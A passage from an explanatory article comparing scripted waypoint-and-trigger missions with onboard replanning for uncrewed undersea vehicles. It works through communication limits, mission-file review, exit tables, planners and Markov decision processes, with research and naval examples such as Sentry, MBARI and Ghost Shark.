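# Scripted mission plans versus onboard replanning for uncrewed undersea vehicles

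## What are the two designs, and why does the choice matter under water?

An uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV) is a submersible with no crew and no cable to a ship. Scientists usually call it an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) and use it to map the sea floor and measure the water, including under ice where ships cannot go. Navies use it to hunt mines, listen for submarines and gather intelligence. Small vehicles fit in the back of a van and return the same day. The largest are more than twice as long as a bus, and makers of big vehicles advertise missions of several weeks.

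Nobody can communicate with the vehicle for most of a long mission, so its operators have to decide before launch how it will behave if conditions at sea differ from what they expected. They can do this in two broad ways.

One design is a scripted mission, a sequence of waypoints and actions that people write, review and approve, and that nothing on board rewrites. The sequence can include triggers, which are conditions such as a low battery, excess depth or elapsed time. Each trigger starts a response that is also fixed in advance. The most drastic response is an abort, which ends the mission, usually by surfacing or dropping weight.

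The other design is an onboard planner, software that chooses and orders the vehicle's actions to reach stated goals within stated constraints. Constraints are limits that every plan must respect, such as a forbidden area or a minimum battery reserve. When the state of the vehicle or the sea differs from what the plan assumed, the planner replans, meaning it makes a new plan.

A script fails when something happens that nobody wrote a rule for. A planner can cope with more surprises, but nobody can read in advance every plan it might produce, whereas a reviewer can read a whole script before launch.

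### Why a submerged vehicle is out of contact

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. The skin depth is the distance over which a wave's amplitude falls to about 37% of its starting value. In seawater this is roughly 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. Navies broadcast to submarines at around 20,000 hertz, which gives a skin depth of about 1.8 metres, so a very powerful shore station can reach a receiver some 10 to 20 metres down. The vehicle cannot reply, because a transmitter for that band needs an enormous aerial. Satellite links and GPS work above a billion hertz, where the formula no longer holds exactly and the signal fades within about a centimetre. A submerged vehicle therefore loses GPS position fixes as well as satellite messages.

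Sound travels much further, but seawater absorbs high-pitched sound far more than low-pitched sound, about 1 decibel per kilometre at 10 kilohertz and more than 30 at 100 kilohertz. Long links therefore have to use low frequencies, which carry little data. Echoes from the surface and the sea floor also blur the signal. Sound is slow too, at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message sent 10 kilometres and its reply take about 13 seconds in transit.

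| Link | Typical range | Typical data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very-low-frequency radio from shore | Thousands of kilometres, but only 10–20 m below the surface; receive only | 50–300 bits per second |
| Blue-green light | Tens of metres, up to about 100 m in clear water | Megabits per second |
| Acoustic modem, short range | Up to about 1 km | Tens of kilobits per second |
| Acoustic modem, medium range | 2–10 km | Hundreds of bits to a few kilobits per second |
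| Low-frequency sound | Hundreds of kilometres | A few bits to tens of bits per second |
| Satellite, with the aerial above water | Worldwide | 2.4 kilobits per second on older services, hundreds on newer ones |

At one kilobit per second, a one-megabyte sonar image takes more than two hours to send. A short status message is practical over the same link if a receiver is within range.

Surfacing solves the problem, but a vehicle that moves at 3 knots and climbs at 20 degrees needs about half an hour to come up from 1,000 metres and another half hour to go back down. Scientists may find this delay a nuisance, but surfacing may defeat the purpose of a naval mission, since radar or a camera can pick up the aerial and a listener can locate the transmission.

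Contact with a submerged vehicle is possible. The Royal Navy (2025) announced in August that it had communicated with Excalibur, its 12-metre experimental vehicle, while it was submerged on the other side of the world. But the limits in the table still apply to the last stretch of water, so such a two-way link needs an aerial or a relay close to the vehicle. A vehicle alone in mid-ocean, or in waters where a relay buoy would reveal its presence, has no aerial or relay nearby.

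### From a fixed sequence to goal reasoning

Several designs fall between a bare list of waypoints and a vehicle that picks its own goals. One event is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose a vehicle leaves on a 30-day mission, with ten days to travel 720 nautical miles out, ten to survey a patch of sea floor, and ten to return. It moves at 3 knots through the water, or 72 miles a day. Its battery holds 33 days of energy at that speed, and the operators want three days' worth left at the end. At the start of day 9, with 144 miles of the outward leg to go, it meets an unforecast head current of 1.5 knots, which halves its progress and turns the remaining two days of travel into four. Assume the current affects only this stretch and is gone by the return. The vehicle could keep to its timetable by speeding up to 4.5 knots, but propulsion power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so those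 two days would use nearly seven days of energy.

**Fixed sequence.** If the plan's steps are tied to position, the vehicle continues to the next waypoint, arrives two days late, completes the survey and reaches home on day 32 with one day of energy left instead of three. If the steps are tied to the clock, the vehicle begins the survey on day 11 as planned, but 72 miles short of the right place.

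**Sequence with triggers.** Suppose the plan also includes a rule that the vehicle must surface and wait for recovery once its battery falls to three days of energy. The rule takes effect at the end of day 30, when the vehicle is 144 miles from home. It surfaces and waits, even though it has enough energy to get back. A rule such as "if you reach the survey area late, leave out the last lines" would have worked better, but someone had to think of it before launch. Some formats, such as the US Naval Postgraduate School's mission format, make such rules easier to write by letting every step branch on success or failure.

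In **plan repair**, the software changes part of the existing plan and keeps the rest. It cuts the survey from ten days to eight and leaves the return leg unchanged, and the vehicle gets home on day 30 with its reserve intact. Anyone who had read the original plan would recognise almost all of the new one.

In **full replanning**, the planner discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from the vehicle's current position and battery charge. It uses a domain model, which describes each action the vehicle can take, including its conditions, its effects and the resources it uses. The new plan might take the vehicle deeper, where currents are weaker according to the model, and then run the survey lines in reverse order from the far side. This may save more of the survey than repairing the old plan would. The operators approved the goals, constraints and model, but they have never seen the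 new route.

With **goal reasoning**, the software can change its goals as well as how it reaches them. It might abandon the survey and spend ten days measuring an unforecast current because it ranks that above making a map. An oceanographer might welcome the change, but a hydrographic office that had promised someone the map would not.

What people approve before launch therefore shifts from actions to rules about actions, then to goals and a model, and finally to a way of ranking goals. Steering around an obstacle does not count as replanning here, because a scripted vehicle can avoid a rock and then resume its sequence. A vehicle can also combine the two designs, either by following a script on the way out and using a planner for the survey, or by running a planner with a few fixed aborts added.

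### Three parts of human intent

Supporters of each design say it does what the people who launch the vehicle want. What those people want can be separated into three parts. Their written orders are the actions or goals they put into the vehicle. Their purpose is the reason for the mission. Their limits are the things that must not happen under any circumstances.

The current on day 9 led the two designs to different results. The fixed sequence carried out every written order and delivered the whole map, but it broke the limit on battery reserve. Plan repair kept to the limit by dropping survey lines that the operators had ordered, and still delivered most of the map. Which was more faithful depends on whether the reserve or the last fifth of the map mattered more. A list of waypoints does not include that information, and a planner has it only if somebody wrote it down as a goal, a cost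 or a constraint.

Some limits are so obvious to the people involved that they may never write them into the mission file. Surfacing after a breakdown is sensible if a research ship is on its way, but in a contested strait it lets whoever reaches the vehicle first take it. On 8 September 2026 Iran said that it had captured an American underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US Central Command spokesperson as saying that the vehicle had malfunctioned during a survey and had lain dead in the water for more than a day. The survey had failed by then, but outsiders can't judge whether the vehicle obeyed its orders, because the command did not explain the defect and the vehicle's programmed response to a breakdown is not public. The spokesperson also said that it carried no classified sonar or radar and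 had collected no sensitive data. If so, the operators' choice of equipment enforced one limit regardless of how the software behaved.

### Why the choice is pressing now

Navies are buying vehicles that can stay down for weeks, and they have begun to arm them. In April 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, opened the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform (CAMP) programme to find vehicles that could travel more than 1,000 nautical miles and carry payloads up to 21 feet long. A DIU spokesperson likened an earlier class of large vehicle to a van and the CAMP class to a moving truck (DefenseScoop, *DIU soliciting industry for supersized underwater drones*). In March 2026 DIU and the US Navy selected Dive-XL, a vehicle built by the defence company Anduril. It has a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles, according to Fletcher (2026, *US Navy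 partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*). The contract includes a long-range demonstration within four months of the award (Breaking Defense, *DIU, Navy tap Anduril to prototype Dive-XL autonomous submarine*). Kongsberg and Oceaneering joined the programme in July to do design work (Marine Technology News, 2026, *KONGSBERG, Oceaneering to Support Autonomous Defense Combat Program for XLUUV*).

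Anduril promotes Dive-XL as able to spend weeks under water "without surfacing or intervention", according to Naval News' *Anduril's Dive-XL Setting New Standards for Maritime Autonomy* (2024). Ocean News' *DIU and US Navy Select Anduril for XL-AUV Program* gives the company's own totals for all its undersea vehicles, which had together covered 42,355 kilometres in 6,752 hours by the time of the CAMP selection. At that average speed of about 3.4 knots, 2,000 nautical miles would take 25 days. The combined experience is modest, equal in hours to little more than nine 30-day missions.

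Australia is further along with its Ghost Shark, which Breaking Defense describes as similar to Dive-XL. Anduril, the Royal Australian Navy and the country's defence science agency developed it jointly. The first prototype arrived in April 2024, according to ASCA, the government's accelerator for new military technology. The navy formally adopted the vehicle in September 2025. Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy's Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?* puts the investment at A$1.7 billion. On 19 October 2026 the government revealed some of the payloads in the Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026). They include sea mines and swarms of aerial drones, according to eNCA's *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026).

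Five weeks earlier, on 13 September, Britain's Excalibur had fired an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a Scottish test range. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) calls it the first torpedo that either country had launched from an uncrewed undersea vessel. According to Allison's *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (2026), it was an exercise weapon, and engineers were testing its mechanical, electrical and software connections to the vehicle. The trial shows that such a vehicle can launch a torpedo, but it is not evidence that onboard software chose the target or when to fire.

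Much less is public about how any of these vehicles plan. Soldier Systems' *Defense Innovation Unit Releases Solicitation for Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform* reprints DIU's requirements for CAMP, which cover autonomous navigation, guidance, collision avoidance and remote operation. They also include "Minimize surface expression and duration", which in practice means fewer chances to get a decision from a human. Either a scripted vehicle or one with a planner could meet all of these requirements. Ghost Shark's developers started from an earlier Anduril vehicle, Dive-LD (the model that Iran says it captured), and from Lattice, which SLDinfo describes as an operating system powered by artificial intelligence. That description fits anything from triggers to goal reasoning.

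The October disclosures, also covered in Arthur's *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (2026), were about what the vehicle carries. The secrecy is partly deliberate. The Naval Historical Society of Australia quotes a remark about what potential adversaries will learn of Ghost Shark, "not that we're going to give them any specifics at all". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Dive-XL, Ghost Shark or Excalibur can change its route or its goals while submerged, or which actions need a person's approval first. Project CUTLASS, the follow-on to the torpedo trial, may clarify some of this. It will use Dive-XL and cover command and control as well as payloads, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026).

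## How does a waypoint-and-trigger mission work, and what can a reviewer see in it?

Scientists publish far more about their vehicles' software than navies do, so a scripted mission is easiest to follow from start to finish on a research vehicle. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operates one such vehicle, Sentry, for American scientists to map and photograph the sea floor down to 6,000 metres. Thierauf (2025) reports in *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy* that Sentry's mission software, Mission Controller, has run more than 700 dives.

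### One dive with Sentry

The expedition leader usually writes a Sentry mission, according to the National Deep Submergence Facility's *AUV Sentry Users Guide* (2018), and does so at sea. In Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *A Scientists Guide to AUV Sentry Cruise Planning and Proposal Writing* (2016), the operators advise scientists not to plan individual missions before the cruise, because the plans nearly always change. Any review therefore takes place on the ship, for a dive that lasts about a day. At 1 metre per second, 23 hours of sonar mapping covers roughly 80 kilometres of survey lines.

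The leader enters waypoints, zones of interest and altitude changes into a standard set of programs written in Matlab, a language for technical computing. The programs produce a series of command strings, which Mission Controller executes in order.

*At Sea With Sentry* (Lindzey, 2020) describes a dive from the viewpoint of an engineer on the team. Sentry starts with extra weights and sinks at about 0.6 metres per second. Near the bottom it drops some of the weights and becomes neutrally buoyant. It then swims its survey lines for 8 to 20 hours or more, drops its remaining weights and floats up.

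Each of these stages consists of smaller steps with their own end conditions. For the descent, Thierauf explains, the software turns the fins to the right angle and waits until the vehicle is near the expected depth. It then waits for a reading from the Doppler sonar, which measures height above the sea floor and speed over it. When the height is right, the thrusters push upwards to slow the vehicle, and the weights drop.

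Several triggers can end the dive early. Sentry releases its ascent weights if the battery falls below 9%, if a critical program stops running, or if there are no survey lines left to follow. Two acoustic transponders also have a countdown timer. They have their own batteries and control the weight release directly, so the timer works even if every main computer has failed.

Because running out of lines counts as a trigger, the expedition leader ends every mission with a holding pattern. Sentry stays near the sea floor, where no ship can hit it, until the operators are ready and send the command to come up. Someone who read the mission without knowing about the trigger might think the holding pattern wastes battery.

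The operators can also send commands by sound to change the speed or altitude, or to shift the whole survey sideways, but they cannot send a new plan. Woods Hole is developing an onboard planner, DINOS-R, to replace Mission Controller.

### From "go to waypoint" to fins and thrusters

A waypoint is only a position, which the vehicle has to turn into movement. Sentry does this in layers that are visible in its records. The National Deep Submergence Facility's *Data Deliverables Summary for AUV Sentry* lists separate files for the mission controller's goals, the flight controller, and the thrusters and servos.

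The mission controller sets the goal, such as following a particular line at 1 metre per second and 5 metres above the bottom. The flight controller compares that goal with the vehicle's estimated position, speed and altitude, and calculates the amount and direction of thrust needed. Servos then turn the fins, and the four thrusters mounted on them speed up or slow down. The cycle repeats until the vehicle reaches the end of the line and the mission controller supplies the next goal.

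The mission covers only the top layer of control, and a small change there can have an unexpected effect on the lower layers. On one dive, Sentry struggled to hold its altitude at 1 metre per second, so the operators ordered a lower speed. According to Lindzey, that also switched the vehicle to a different control scheme, after which it followed its lines properly. The altitude problem turned out to be caused by a broken fin servo. A reviewer looking at the mission would have seen the speed setting, but not that it also selected the control scheme.

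### Reading a mission file

The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California has put some of its mission files online. MBARI (2019) prepared one for a survey it expected to take 26 hours and 55 minutes. A utility program generated the file from a list of waypoints, and the header includes a warning to check the script carefully.

The steps run from the bottom of the file to the top. This is what one leg looks like in the order in which the vehicle carries it out:

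| Step | What the vehicle does | What ends the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets a GPS fix at the surface | One fix; the mission aborts if none arrives in 24 hours |
| 2 | Waits with no forward speed | 60 seconds |
| 3 | Gathers speed on the surface | 30 seconds |
| 4 | Dives with its nose 30 degrees down | 5 metres' depth, or 60 seconds |
| 5 | Swims to the waypoint, moving up and down between 10 and 200 metres | Coming within 10 metres of the waypoint, or 3,600 seconds |
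| 6 | Climbs with its nose 20 degrees up | 2 metres' depth, or 1,200 seconds |

A careful reader with no programming experience can follow this and find things to query. For example, according to a comment in the file, the mission-wide depth limit is 5 metres beyond the commanded depth and the abort depth is 10 metres beyond it, so the two should be 5 metres apart. The actual settings are 210 and 220 metres, which are 10 metres apart. The vehicle follows the settings, but only the author can explain which gap was intended.

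The mission timer stops the mission after 120% of the expected time, or just over 32 hours. The comments also mark an "added lap", and a reviewer would want to know whether the expected time was estimated before or after someone added that lap.

Other points are harder to settle from the file alone. The mission-wide minimum altitude is 30 metres, but the last legs near the shore allow 12. Which limit applies depends on how the vehicle's software ranks its behaviours. These vehicles commonly use layered control, in which several behaviours run at once and a higher-ranking one overrides the others.

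MBARI's *mbts_sci2* (2024), a mission for a long-range vehicle, is arranged more clearly. The vehicle visits five waypoints in order, surfaces every hour to communicate, and stops after 48 hours. Throughout the mission it must stay shallower than 205 metres, at least 5 metres off the bottom and at least 2 kilometres offshore. Its normal working limits are slightly stricter, at 200 metres' depth and 9 metres off the bottom. The mission file sets the numbers, but a separate file that it draws on contains the instructions for enforcing the outer limits, so a thorough reviewer has to read both.

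Logs from Rutgers University's gliders show that triggers fire in practice. (A glider moves by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn the rise and fall into forward motion.) In July 2016, a glider aborted because it had gone too deep (Rutgers, 2016). In September 2024, a glider surfaced because it had been out of contact for too long (Rutgers, 2024). It had aborted nine times since its last reset, most recently three days earlier, because of an error in a surfacing behaviour with the same label as the one that had now brought it up. The software had failed that time even though the rule it was carrying out was sensible on paper.

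### Giving every ending its own next step

A weakness of step 5 in the MBARI table is that the file gives the same instructions whether the step ends because the vehicle reached the waypoint or because time ran out. In both cases, the vehicle climbs to the surface and looks for a GPS fix.

Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee of the US Naval Postgraduate School developed a format in which each ending has its own next step. They call it the Mission Execution Automaton (MEA). A mission consists of phases, such as "search area A", and each phase can end in three ways:

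- **Success:** the vehicle has done what the phase required.
- **Failure:** the vehicle cannot do it, or has run out of time.
- **Exception:** the vehicle is about to break a constraint.

Each exit from a phase leads to a named next phase. The constraints can apply to one phase, several phases, or the whole mission. For example, a constraint might require the vehicle to stay either 1,000 metres away from a shipping lane or at least 20 metres deep.

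The design copies the chain of command on a crewed submarine. The top layer decides what to do next, like the captain, the middle layer carries out each task, like the watch officers, and the bottom layer moves the control surfaces. The MEA is only the top layer. It starts a phase, waits for one of the three responses, and then starts the next phase.

In mathematical terms, let Q be the set of all phases and F the end states, where the mission stops. The mission is then a function

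δ: (Q \ F) × {success, failure, exception} → Q

which takes the current phase and the way it ended, and gives the next phase. The number of exits is three times the number of phases that are not end states. The designers also forbid loops, phases that the vehicle can never reach, and dead ends other than the end states. With a time limit on every phase, the mission is certain to finish.

The school has a format for writing such missions, the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which is based on XML, a way of labelling data that both people and computers can read. Brutzman (2012), in *AUV Workbench Mission Report*, shows an early version as a table of four goals, with one column for the next goal on success and another for the next goal on failure. It had no exception column yet.

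An officer reviewing even that simple table would find something to ask about. If the search of area C fails, the vehicle goes on to meet a second vehicle, but if the search succeeds, it heads straight for the recovery point and the second vehicle waits for a meeting that never happens. This may be deliberate. The mission ran only in simulation, with a flat sea, no current and no navigation error.

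### Three requirements for a mission someone can answer for

The designers want an officer to be able to take responsibility for what the vehicle does. For that, they set three requirements.

Semantic correctness means the operator fully understands the mission and can be sure it will move from each task to the next as intended in all foreseeable circumstances. The three exits serve this purpose because the operator has to decide in advance what should follow each one.

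Consistent clarity means that the vehicle executes the description the operator approved, and that nothing can change its meaning on the way. Many working systems fall short of this. Sentry's expedition leader works in Matlab, and the vehicle receives command strings. *Implementing Arrays and Macros for TethysL* (Rettig, 2019) explains that MBARI's operators can write in TethysL, a language intended to be easy to read, while the vehicle's core mission language is XML. A reviewer who reads only the first version has to trust the translation, though it may well be perfect. Godin, Bellingham and colleagues (2010), in *Scripting language for state configured layered control*, wanted the XML language itself to let non-programmers plan missions and still be highly certain what the vehicle would do.

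Executable composition means that the mission uses only behaviours that people already trust this particular vehicle to perform. The vehicle must also recognise when a task has failed or when it is about to break a constraint. For example, a vehicle cannot reliably follow an order to stay 2 kilometres from other ships if it cannot detect a ship at that distance.

### Checking 24 exits

Suppose an officer who can't program has to approve the following draft. It has eight phases and two end states. "Pickup" means the vehicle surfaces and waits for its ship, and "Stop" means it surfaces wherever it is and switches on a beacon. Besides the constraints in the table, the draft requires the battery to hold at least three days of energy in every phase.

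| Phase | Constraint | On success | On failure | On exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dive to 50 metres | No water in the hull | 2 | Stop | Stop |
| 2. Travel to area A | Stay out of the fishing zone | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Surface for a GPS fix | No ship within 2 km | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4. Survey area A | Stay 10 metres off the bottom | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5. Photograph objects found in A | Stay 3 metres off the bottom | 6 | 6 | 6 |
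| 6. Survey area B | Stay 10 metres off the bottom | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7. Surface and report | No ship within 2 km | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8. Return to the pickup point | Stay out of the fishing zone | Pickup | Stop | Stop |

Eight phases with three exits each make 24 exits. For each one, the officer asks whether the plan sends the vehicle to the right phase next. If the survey of area A fails, for instance, the vehicle skips the photographs and tries area B, which seems reasonable.

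The exception exit from phase 3 is a mistake. The vehicle takes this exit when a ship is too close for it to surface safely, and the exit leads to phase 7, "surface and report". The constraint on phase 7 should prevent the vehicle from surfacing, but the vehicle would then go home without surveying anything. The officer changes the exit to phase 4, so that the vehicle surveys area A without the position fix.

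The battery rule has the same flaw as the one in the 30-day example. In phase 8, it would stop a vehicle that still had enough energy to get home. The rule should cover only phases 1 to 7. If the battery then runs low during the survey of area A, the vehicle moves on to phase 6. It is still in breach of the rule there, so it passes straight through phases 6 and 7 to the return leg.

Both corrections required the officer to know what the mission was for and what the sea is like, but not how to read code. The Naval Postgraduate School's software also lets a person rehearse the mission at a keyboard. The program shows a phase, the person types how it ended, and the program shows the next one. The top layer handles a typed answer the same way it handles one from the vehicle.

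The corrected table allows 413 different sequences of endings, from a dive that fails at once to a mission in which everything works. The next phase depends only on the current phase and how it ended, so the officer can check 24 exits instead of 413 sequences. Longer missions need many more exits. Because the top layer has no memory of earlier phases, it cannot respond to a failure in phase 4 differently depending on whether the journey there was easy or hard, unless somebody adds more phases.

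Blank cells need particular care. The lifeboat-tracking mission in Brutzman and McGhee's *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (2019) has default rules for exits that nobody has drawn. A missing failure exit defaults to the success exit. A missing exception exit defaults to a mission-wide exception phase if there is one, and otherwise to the failure exit. An officer who did not know this might approve a mission in which the vehicle carries on after a failure as if it had succeeded.

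### What the officer cannot see

Approving all 24 exits does not show that the vehicle can carry out the phases. An AVCL search order can specify an area, a range of depths and an 80% chance of finding the target, but the middle layer chooses the route. Nobody can test a search routine on every possible sea floor, so the designers rely on the time limit, which turns an endless search into an ordinary failure with its own exit. The limit works well for a routine that gets stuck, but it helps less with one that finishes on time and misses the target.

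The exits also depend on the vehicle recognising success, and its sensor readings can be wrong. Noisy readings from Sentry's Doppler sonar sometimes make the software detect the bottom too early, so the vehicle drops its descent weights while still far above the seafloor. In an MEA, the descent phase would have ended in success. Lindzey points out that dropping the weights early is much better than hitting the bottom at 1 metre per second, and Sentry's operators can order the vehicle to drive down.

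Navigation errors can also go unnoticed. Sentry has no good way to measure its drift in the middle of the water column, so its software treats the drift as zero. The operators find the real drift by tracking Sentry from the ship, then send the vehicle a correction. Without that correction, Sentry could complete every line of a survey hundreds of metres from the right place.

Some events have no exit of their own. The same failure exit covers every kind of failure, so if the sonar breaks in phase 4 of the example, the vehicle goes on to survey area B with a broken sonar, just as it would if the first survey had failed for some local reason. If the vehicle does not recognise an event at all, it takes no exit until it reaches a time limit or violates a constraint. On one Sentry dive, a corrupted bit in a sensor reading made the position estimate unstable and the vehicle ran away. The person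 on watch noticed and stepped in. Lindzey wrote that the team was still discovering new kinds of failure after 550 dives, nearly all of which had somebody listening on a ship.

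## How does an onboard planner make a new plan?

An onboard planner works out its next steps during the mission from its goals, its constraints and its domain model, so there is no table of exits for an officer to check.

### Three surveys on one battery

Suppose a vehicle has 100 units of battery and could carry out three surveys, each of which the operators have given a value. To keep the arithmetic simple, the battery use for each survey includes travel to the survey area, and the trip home takes 20 units from anywhere.

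| Survey | Estimated battery cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 5 |

All three surveys and the trip home would take 110 units, so the planner must drop at least one survey. A and B take 90 units, including the trip home, and are worth 16. A and C take 80 and are worth 15, while B and C take 70 and are worth 11. The planner picks A and B, and the vehicle sets off for A.

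The current at A is stronger than forecast, and the survey uses 55 units instead of 40, leaving 45. B and the trip home need 50, so the vehicle would be 5 units short. The planner repeats the comparison with the new battery reading and switches to C, which needs 40 units including the trip home. The vehicle gets back with 5 units left, having completed surveys worth 15.

Now suppose the vehicle had a script for A and then B, with a trigger that sends it home when the battery falls to 20 units. It would start B with 45 units and use 25 of the 30 units the survey needs before the trigger fired. It would reach home with an empty battery and five-sixths of survey B, which may or may not be useful.

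The script's author could have prevented this by adding a rule to go to C instead if fewer than 50 units remain after A. A careful author would probably think of that with three surveys, but ten surveys allow 1,024 possible selections, or nearly ten million if the order matters, so the author has to guess which ones will be needed.

### What goes into the planner

*Online plan modification in uncertain resource-constrained environments* (Harris, Hawes and Dearden, 2021) describes a simulated survey vehicle in enough detail to show what a planner needs.

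The goals are datasets from particular survey areas, and a scientist gives each a value. A dataset counts only if it reaches the scientists, either by satellite during the mission or when a ship recovers the vehicle. The vehicle also earns a reward for finishing before its battery runs out, and a larger one for finishing at the agreed place, because a ship has to change course to collect it from anywhere else.

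The domain model contains seven actions. Four of them are enough to show the pattern:

| Action | Conditions | Effects | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | The vehicle is at the starting point of the leg | It is at the other end | Battery |
| Collect a dataset | It is in the right survey area | The dataset is on board | Battery and memory |
| Transmit a dataset | It is at the surface with the dataset on board | The scientists have the data, and the memory is free again | Battery |
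| End the mission | None besides enough battery | The vehicle waits where it is for recovery | Battery |

The other three are diving, surfacing and handing over data at recovery. Since nobody can predict battery use exactly, the model gives most actions an average battery use and a spread. The vehicle may start an action only if its battery holds at least the average plus one standard deviation. Harris and colleagues assume battery use follows a bell-shaped distribution, so that margin is enough about 84% of the time.

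Many planners take models written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation. *Plan your Self-Adaptation! Ontology-Mediated Task and Architecture Co-adaptation Planning for Robots* (2026) uses PDDL to model a pipeline inspection with three actions: search for the pipeline, follow and inspect it, and recharge. Many surprises don't require a new mission plan. If the water turns murky during the search, for example, the vehicle searches from a lower altitude but keeps the same order of tasks. A critically low battery does change the order, because the vehicle has to break off and recharge.

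The planner must reject any plan that breaks a constraint, however valuable the plan is. In the three-survey example, getting home is a constraint, so the planner would reject B after the overrun even if B were worth a thousand points. Harris and colleagues instead let their vehicle finish away from the agreed place if that is the safest course, but it loses part of the reward. Someone has to decide, for each limit, whether breaking it rules a plan out or only reduces the reward.

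The planner also needs an estimate of the current state, including the vehicle's position, its remaining battery and memory, and the datasets on board. Undetected drift can put a scripted survey in the wrong place, and it makes a planner work out an otherwise sensible route from the wrong starting position.

With these inputs, the software searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goals. It can work backwards from a goal through the conditions each action requires. For example, to transmit a dataset, the vehicle must be at the surface with the data on board, so it must first have travelled to the survey area and collected the data. The software builds different sequences, discards any that break a constraint, and keeps the one with the best balance between value and resources used.

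Finally, the usual way to decide when to replan is to compare the vehicle's energy use and progress with the plan's predictions, and make a new plan if the gap is large. A vehicle hardly ever uses exactly the average amount of battery, so a planner that reacted to every difference would make a new plan after almost every action.

### The problem in mathematical form

Researchers often write this kind of problem as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

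- **S**, the set of states. One state might be "at area B, submerged, 45 units of battery, dataset A on board".
- **A**, the set of actions.
- **T(s, a, s′)**, the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- **R(s, a, s′)**, the reward for that step.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the vehicle got there. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that matters, such as which surveys are complete.

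The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state the vehicle might reach. The officer's exit table is a coarse policy that people wrote by hand. To find the best policy, let V(s) be the total reward the vehicle can expect from state s onwards if it always chooses well. Then

V(s) = maximum over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next, and V is zero once the mission is over. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best next action plus the value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possible outcomes.

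The three surveys show how this works. Suppose survey A has four chances in five of costing 40 units and one in five of costing 55. After A, the vehicle has either 60 units or 45. With 60 its best choice is B, worth 6, and with 45 its best choice is C, worth 5. Starting with A is therefore worth

10 + (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 5) = 15.8

and no other first survey does better. By comparison, a fixed plan of A and then B is worth 14.8 on average, if an unfinished survey counts for nothing. A fixed plan of A and then C is worth 15, because the vehicle can always complete it. So once the risk of an overrun is part of the calculation, the best fixed plan is no longer A and B. The policy beats both fixed plans because it leaves the choice between B and C until the cost of A is known.

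### Why the vehicle cannot compute the exact answer

The equation has to hold for every state. Harris and colleagues point out that their vehicle has infinitely many states, because battery charge and free memory can take any value within a range. They note that a standard solver cannot handle the problem until someone divides those ranges into steps.

Bresina, Dearden and colleagues (2013), in *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*, tried this for a Mars rover, which also has limited power and infrequent contact with its operators. In their small example, the rover would approach a target, dig, back away and take an image, with two alternative branches in case time or energy ran low. They divided time into 420 steps and energy into 200, which gave about 2.7 million states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions, and a real day's plan for a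 rover has around a hundred actions.

The same growth occurs in planning undersea surveys. Thirty possible surveys, each either done or not done, have more than a billion combinations. If the planner also distinguishes 100 levels of battery, a table of values with four bytes per entry would fill more than 400 gigabytes, even without the vehicle's position or the state of the tide. A computer with a thousand times the capacity could add only about ten more surveys to the table.

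*Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) notes that computation competes with propulsion and sensing for limited power on long deployments. A long calculation to find a slightly more efficient route may use more energy than it saves.

Practical planners therefore look for a good plan, not necessarily the best one. One shortcut is to plan as if every action will use its average amount of resources, and then calculate the chance that the plan will succeed. Harris and colleagues do this and let the user set the lowest acceptable chance. In the three-survey example, doing A and then B has an 80% chance of completion, so a user who required 95% would get a plan for A and C from the start.

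Another shortcut is to sample possible futures instead of calculating them all. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to choose a glider's direction each time it surfaces. This planner is not onboard, since the glider receives its instructions by satellite, but it solves the same mathematical problem and has little time, because the glider floats for only 5 to 10 minutes while it sends its data.

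The planner simulates many possible dives before choosing the glider's next direction. It adds random errors to the forecast currents and to the glider's motion, so the same dive can end in different places. It builds a tree of dives and their possible outcomes, several dives deep, and explores promising branches more often but still tries some of the others. Where a branch stops short of the destination, the planner roughly estimates the remaining time from earlier trips, which were typically 1.77 times as long as a straight line. It builds several trees in parallel, and the direction that ranks first in the most trees becomes the next instruction.

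However fast a planner can replan, some preparations have to be in the plan before anything goes wrong. Bresina and colleagues give the example of a backup system that has to warm up before use. If the planner considers the backup only after the main system has failed, it may be too late. There are too many possible failures to prepare for all of them, so the planner has to concentrate on the important ones.

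### T-REX and the problem of slow planning

MBARI built the Teleo-Reactive Executive (T-REX), one of the best-documented onboard planners for undersea vehicles, and used it on scientific surveys in Monterey Bay.

The planner's developers set out to address a weakness in the traditional way of controlling a robot, which is to repeatedly measure the surroundings, make a plan and act on it. McGann, Py and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* that the world can change faster than the planner can plan. If a plan takes a minute to compute and conditions change every second, the plan is out of date by the time it is ready. The robot may then keep abandoning plans without making progress.

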